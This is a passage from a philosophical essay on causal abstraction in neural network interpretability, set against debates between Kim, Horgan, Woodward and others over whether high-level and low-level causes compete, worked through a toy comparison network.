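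A hidden pathway can also have effects that a test misses. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third answer, C, which depends partly on a value from the context. In natural runs this value must exceed 1.25 for the answer to be C, but after the first alteration 0.75 is enough. A researcher who tested only contexts with values below 0.75 would see nothing unusual. Nobody can test every context, so Grant and colleagues recommend trying several and reporting how far the activations moved from natural ones.

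### Keeping swaps close to natural activations

To address this, the researchers train DAS with a second goal. The high-level model determines which values its variables should have after a swap. The researchers find natural runs with those values, average their activations, and reward DAS for producing activations close to that average.

They tried this on the price task that Wu and colleagues had used with Alpaca. When they gave the new goal a small weight, the altered activations moved closer to natural ones and the IIA did not fall. In an artificial task with ten classes, they trained one version only to produce the right outputs and another only to stay close to the averages. Both had an IIA above 99 percent. The distance from natural activations along the dimensions that mattered was 0.032 for the first and 0.007 for the second.

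The second version also did better when the researchers learned the directions on one group of classes and tested them on another. Across these tests, the distance in training accounted for 73 percent of the variation in accuracy on the new classes. So even someone who only wants to control a network has a practical reason to care about natural states.

The method reduces harmless departures along with harmful ones, and Grant and colleagues say that it isn't guaranteed to remove hidden pathways. The average is also a questionable target, because an average of natural patterns may not be natural. In the example with three units, the average of the two A patterns is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which makes all three units 0, so the network outputs "B".

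Baumgartner's objection to interventionism was also about a side effect, since nobody can change B1 without changing the activations that realize it. No experiment could avoid this, because B1 is just a fact about those activations. An unnatural state, by contrast, results from a particular way of intervening. We can measure how unnatural it is and often avoid it, for example by swapping h1 and h2 together.

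The same measurements would help interpret the experiments on Claude in which Gurnee and colleagues replaced one concept with another. Doubling the strength of the swaps produced the predicted answer more often. The stronger swaps might have redirected the model's normal reasoning where weaker ones failed, or they might have triggered a pathway that responds only to unusually large activations. Researchers could investigate this by comparing the activations after "France" is replaced with "China" to those from prompts about China.

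## Whether causes at two levels compete in a neural network

Suppose a researcher has tested a high-level variable as carefully as possible. The mapping between the variable and the network's activations is simple, the altered activations stay close to natural ones, and the output changes as the high-level model predicts. A critic can accept all these results and still say that the activations alone caused the output, so further swaps won't settle the disagreement.

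People often raise this objection to language models by saying that they are "just doing matrix multiplication", which calculates all of a layer's weighted sums at once. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) examine this as an argument against the claim that language models have beliefs. They point out that the argument works only if explanations in terms of arithmetic and beliefs compete, so that accepting one means rejecting the other, and the arithmetic explanation is better.

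Most people accept that an action can have both a neural and a psychological explanation. Anyone who cites a model's arithmetic to dismiss its beliefs must also dismiss human beliefs, or explain why the two kinds of explanation compete in networks but not in brains. The completeness of a network's low-level account doesn't explain the difference, because physicalists think brains have a complete low-level account too. Grzankowski and colleagues acknowledge in a note that completeness is a good reason to think that mental and neural causes compete in people too, but they reply that many philosophers would rather accept overdetermination than give up mental causes. Bennett and Horgan would say that nobody has to choose between accepting overdetermination and giving up mental causes.

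Some explanations of a network do compete. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, asks whether language models work with internal representations or just look up answers stored during training. Some evidence comes from a model that predicts moves in the board game Othello. Researchers left a quarter of the tree of possible games out of its training data and tested it on ordinary games. A look-up table would have had no entries for the missing games, but the model made legal moves 99.98 percent of the time, compared with 99.99 percent for a model trained without the gap.

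These two accounts compete because they predict different things about new games. Matrix multiplication doesn't compete with either, because a network would use it to carry out either one. In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner use the term "re-description fallacy" for the mistake of thinking that describing a network as matrix multiplication can settle a dispute about how its causes are organized. Their point is convincing about explanations, but Kim could agree that the high-level explanation is more useful and still deny that it names a further cause.

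### Four verdicts on one answer

When the comparison network receives (1,0,0,0), the first-layer activations are enough to make it answer "no". Did B1 = 0 cause that answer too?

A reductionist like Kim would count B1 = 0 as a cause if it is nothing more than the pattern (1,0) on this run, but not if it is a further property. In the first case, there is one cause with two names. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) states the same condition for minds: a mental event can cause a physical effect only by being the physical cause.

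Horgan would say yes if the question is about matching pairs, and no if it is about single activations, where the list of causes is complete without B1. He would object to the word "too", because using it adds a cause from one level to a list of causes from another.

For List and Menzies, whether the two levels compete depends on which alternatives are nearest. If all other first pairs are equally near, B1 = 0 made the difference. The pattern (1,0) was sufficient for the network's answer but did not make the difference, so it wasn't a cause. If we measure nearness by the number of changed digits, both made the difference.

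Woodward would count B1 as a cause of the answer, because changing B1 to 1 changes the answer, and either realizer of B1 = 0 has the same effect. The activations are causes as well. He wouldn't ask how much each contributed, since no intervention could separate their contributions.

All four can agree about what the network would do in any experiment, but they disagree about whether two runs have the same cause. The network also answers "no" to (0,1,0,0), where the pattern in h1 and h2 is (0,1).

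| View | Did B1 = 0 cause the "no" to (1,0,0,0)? | Did the pattern (1,0)? | Does the "no" to (0,1,0,0) have the same cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim's reductionist | Yes, as another name for the pattern | Yes | No |
| Horgan | Yes, at the level of pairs | Yes, at the level of activations | Yes at the level of pairs, no at the level of activations |
| List and Menzies, if all other first pairs are equally near | Yes | No | Yes |
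| Woodward | Yes | Yes | They share B1 = 0 but not the pattern |

The last column matters most in practice, because researchers rarely care about a single run. They usually want to claim that many of a model's answers have the same cause.

### What Horgan's view and causal abstraction have in common

Of the four views, Horgan's most closely resembles causal abstraction. No published comparison of the two seems to exist, so the one below is a reconstruction that neither side has endorsed.

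Horgan thinks that every causal claim has a level-parameter, which context sets and people almost never state. In causal abstraction, researchers have to write down the high-level variables, the mapping and the interventions that a claim covers, and these choices serve as the level-parameter. Once they have chosen the circuit, the question of whether h1 = 1 caused C has no answer within it, because the circuit doesn't contain h1.

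They also allow finer distinctions. Under the original mapping, the circuit fits the network if we permit only patterns that inputs produce, but not if we also permit (1,1). Both cases use the same variables, so they don't differ in level, and Horgan's account has no way to represent the difference.

Writing down a model also helps with claims that mix levels, which were a problem for Horgan. If we keep Y in the circuit as a number instead of translating it into "yes" or "no", Y is 0.01 when B1 and B2 differ and 0 when they are equal. This model passes the same tests as the circuit, and "B1 = 0 caused Y to be 0.01" is true in it. Horgan could adopt this solution by saying that context selects a causal model instead of a level. A thought and a racing heart could then belong to one model, as long as it left out the neurons that realize the thought.

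On Horgan's view, it's a mistake to add B1 = 0 to a list of causes that already includes h1 = 1. Causal abstraction also puts the two variables in separate models, with h1 in the network's model and B1 in the circuit. Weslake gives a reason for this separation: it must be possible to fix the variables in one causal model independently, and B1 can't be fixed independently of its realizers.

However, the separation may only reflect a limitation of causal diagrams. According to *Factored space models* (2024), causal abstraction may use several models because an ordinary causal graph can't contain a high-level variable together with the low-level variables that determine it. The paper proposes a language that can describe both together. If this language works, people can ask within a single model whether B1 and h1 compete, and they'll need an argument like Horgan's or Bennett's to answer.

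Both views also treat high-level patterns as objective. Once we choose the circuit, the mapping and the interventions, each of the 256 experiments either matches the circuit's prediction or doesn't. Weslake criticizes the economist James Heckman for concluding that causality is in the mind because models are. People who make a model don't thereby create the causal relations it describes.

### Where they differ

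Horgan's thesis is about what people mean by "cause". Causal abstraction only defines when two models agree about the results of interventions, so Kim could accept every theorem about it and still deny that B1 produces anything. Geiger and colleagues can call their explanations causal because they start from an interventionist view, on which explaining something means identifying what makes a difference to it and how to control it. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues grant that researchers in one sense already know every low-level cause in a network, but they still look for high-level ones. This makes sense only if the levels don't compete, which the mathematics doesn't prove.

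Horgan's thesis could supply the missing premise, but supporting the thesis requires evidence about how people use the word "cause", which experiments on networks can't provide.

The two views also treat exceptions differently. Horgan's generalization about desires and actions holds only when other things are equal, whereas an exact abstraction allows no exceptions. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) says that interpretability research on large networks can be seen as aiming for approximate abstraction, which is closer to Horgan's view. Still, a swap that gives the wrong output lowers the abstraction's score, while a party guest who wants a beer but stays in a conversation does not count against Horgan's generalization.

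Horgan doesn't require a mapping between the levels either. Beckers and Halpern introduce their theory by asking whether a model of beliefs, desires and intentions is a faithful abstraction of a model of neurons. It isn't if no mapping makes the two models agree. Even then, Horgan could count beliefs as causes if behavior depends on them in a rich enough pattern.

In *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, Beckers (2025) argues that a realistic low-level model is often too far removed from the variables of interest for a stable mapping to connect them. For example, what realizes a household's debt depends on banks, records and laws that a model of the household's spending leaves out. Beckers prefers to take high-level models that involve probabilities at face value. This seems reasonable for households, but a mapping is harder to do without in a neural network, because a researcher who doesn't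 know which activations realize B1 can't intervene on it.

Causal abstraction has stricter requirements, but it provides a test that a proposed level can fail. *Comparing Causal Frameworks* (2023) states that several versions of a treatment can be merged into the single value "treated" only if every version has the same outcome in any given case. Suppose a small dose of a drug cures only Ann and a large dose cures only Bob. Each dose cures one of the two patients, but a model that records only who was treated fails the test because it can't predict who recovers.

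Horgan's patterns can fail too, as the pattern for the brick's color did. But he gives no procedure for choosing between high-level accounts that predict the same behavior. The four models of Alpaca's price comparisons would all answer every prompt correctly, so the answer depends on the price in the same way in each model. Only the swaps favored a comparison with each limit over one with the midpoint. Horgan could include dependence on internal states in his patterns, but he would then need a similar test and some restriction on the mappings it allows.

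### Is causal abstraction reduction under another name?

A reductionist can welcome causal abstraction as a precise theory of reduction. Anyone who knows h1 and h2 can calculate B1, and the circuit's rule for C follows from the weights. On this view, saying that B1 = 0 caused the "no" is just a shorter way of saying something about the activations, so there are not two causes that could compete.

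Robertson mentions a theorem by the logician Beth that supports a similar conclusion. Where the theorem applies, supervenience implies reduction, because whatever supervenes can be defined in low-level terms. We don't need the theorem for the comparison network, because the mapping already gives us such a definition of B1.

But many variables can be defined in low-level terms. We can also calculate from h1 and h2 whether the first digit is larger than the second, and this variable failed Woodward's test because making it false has no single effect on the answer. So besides defining high-level variables, causal abstraction distinguishes those that can serve as variables in a causal model from those that can't.

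Defining a high-level kind in lower-level terms doesn't necessarily make it less real, either. Robertson points out that scientists can reduce the theory of viruses to lower-level theories, yet believers in high-level kinds want to count viruses as real. She concludes that these believers need a better account of autonomy than the failure of reduction. But a compatibilist can't show that B1 is a distinct cause just by drawing a second model. According to Weslake, variables in two models have distinct values only if the values represent distinct properties in the world.

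Compatibilists can appeal to multiple realization, which is easier to see across networks than within one. Suppose an engineer replaces the first layer of the comparison network and keeps the later layers. The new units for the first pair are:

- k1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
- k2 = ReLU(1 − x1 − x2)

Two more units, k3 and k4, treat the second pair in the same way.

| First pair | h1, h2 in the old network | k1, k2 in the new network | B1 |
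|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| (1,1) | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| (1,0) | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| (0,1) | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Two zeros mean that the pair matches in the old network and that it differs in the new one. Both networks still give the same answer to each of the sixteen inputs, because the later layers receive only the sum for each pair. These sums are always 0 or 1, and both networks answer "yes" when they are equal.

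The circuit is a constructive abstraction of both networks, with a different mapping for each. If we describe the networks only by their activations, we miss that both compare each pair and then compare the results.

Yetman makes a similar point with an example from the philosopher Shea. We can explain how a squirrel reaches a bird feeder in many conditions by its goal and its representation of the space around it. If we describe only its biology, we need a different explanation for each set of conditions, and the full account is a long list of these joined by "or". Yetman adds that unifying many cases isn't enough by itself, since "what happens, happens" applies to every case without explaining any of them.

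The philosopher Elliott Sober asked why the word "or" should prevent reduction. A reductionist could say that B1 = 0 is the property of having unequal values in h1 and h2, or zeros in k1 and k2, and so on for every possible network. Compatibilists can reply that this list needs a rule for what belongs on it. The patterns have no activations in common, so the obvious rule is that each plays the role of B1 = 0 in its circuit. The reductionist would then be using the high-level model to write the low-level definition.

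A reductionist can avoid the list by giving a separate reduction for each network, as Lewis did for pain in humans and other creatures. The reductionist seems right that when one network answers one input, only its own units are involved, so facts about another network can't give B1 an additional effect. Multiple realization across networks is good evidence that the circuit captures something they share, but it doesn't show that either network contains a cause beyond its activations.

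### Does the network or the researcher determine the level?

Even if reductionists and compatibilists can both use the circuit, researchers still have to choose it over other descriptions. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) reports that researchers use the word "feature" for single neurons, directions in activation space, entries in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary and parts of circuits. The paper attributes this to genuine disagreement about the right level for understanding networks.

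*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) questions whether there is a single right level. Mechanisms can contain other mechanisms. For example, a neuron's firing may be a simple step in one mechanism, but the firing itself is produced by another mechanism. The paper adds that the smaller mechanism needn't be more real, and that which level matters most depends largely on researchers' goals.

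Robertson instead treats the irrelevance of many low-level details as a feature of the world, not of people's perspective or cognitive limits.

More than one description can fit the same network, and whether a description fits doesn't depend on whether anyone has a use for it. For inputs of 0s and 1s, the circuit and a simpler model both fit the comparison network. The simpler model's only intermediate variable, D, records whether exactly one pair differs. A model that relied on whether the first digit is larger would not fit, even if someone wanted to use it.

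The choice among the descriptions that fit depends on the purpose. Someone who wants only to predict the answer can use D, while someone who wants to know whether the network compares the first pair separately needs B1. An engineer worried about broken parts needs the activations. If h2 is stuck at 0, the network classifies (0,1) as a match but still classifies (1,0) as a mismatch. The circuit can't represent this fault because it has one variable for both units.

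Purposes also affect what counts as a fit, because they determine which inputs and interventions a model has to cover and how much error is acceptable. Once people have settled these, whether the model fits depends on the network.

How a network works could favor one level if our purpose is broad enough. Geiger and colleagues say that good explanations suit their users' goals, interests, limitations and background knowledge. But predicting a network's behavior in new conditions requires a description that reflects how the network works and learns. Geiger and colleagues expect the right restrictions on mappings may differ between brains and artificial networks, and between tasks.

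Similarly, the question of whether two networks solve a task in the same way calls for a description above the level of activations, but the person asking doesn't decide the answer. The two networks with different first layers do solve the task in the same way. A network with one hidden unit for each of the sixteen inputs and a stored answer for each unit would solve it differently, at least if only linear mappings are allowed.
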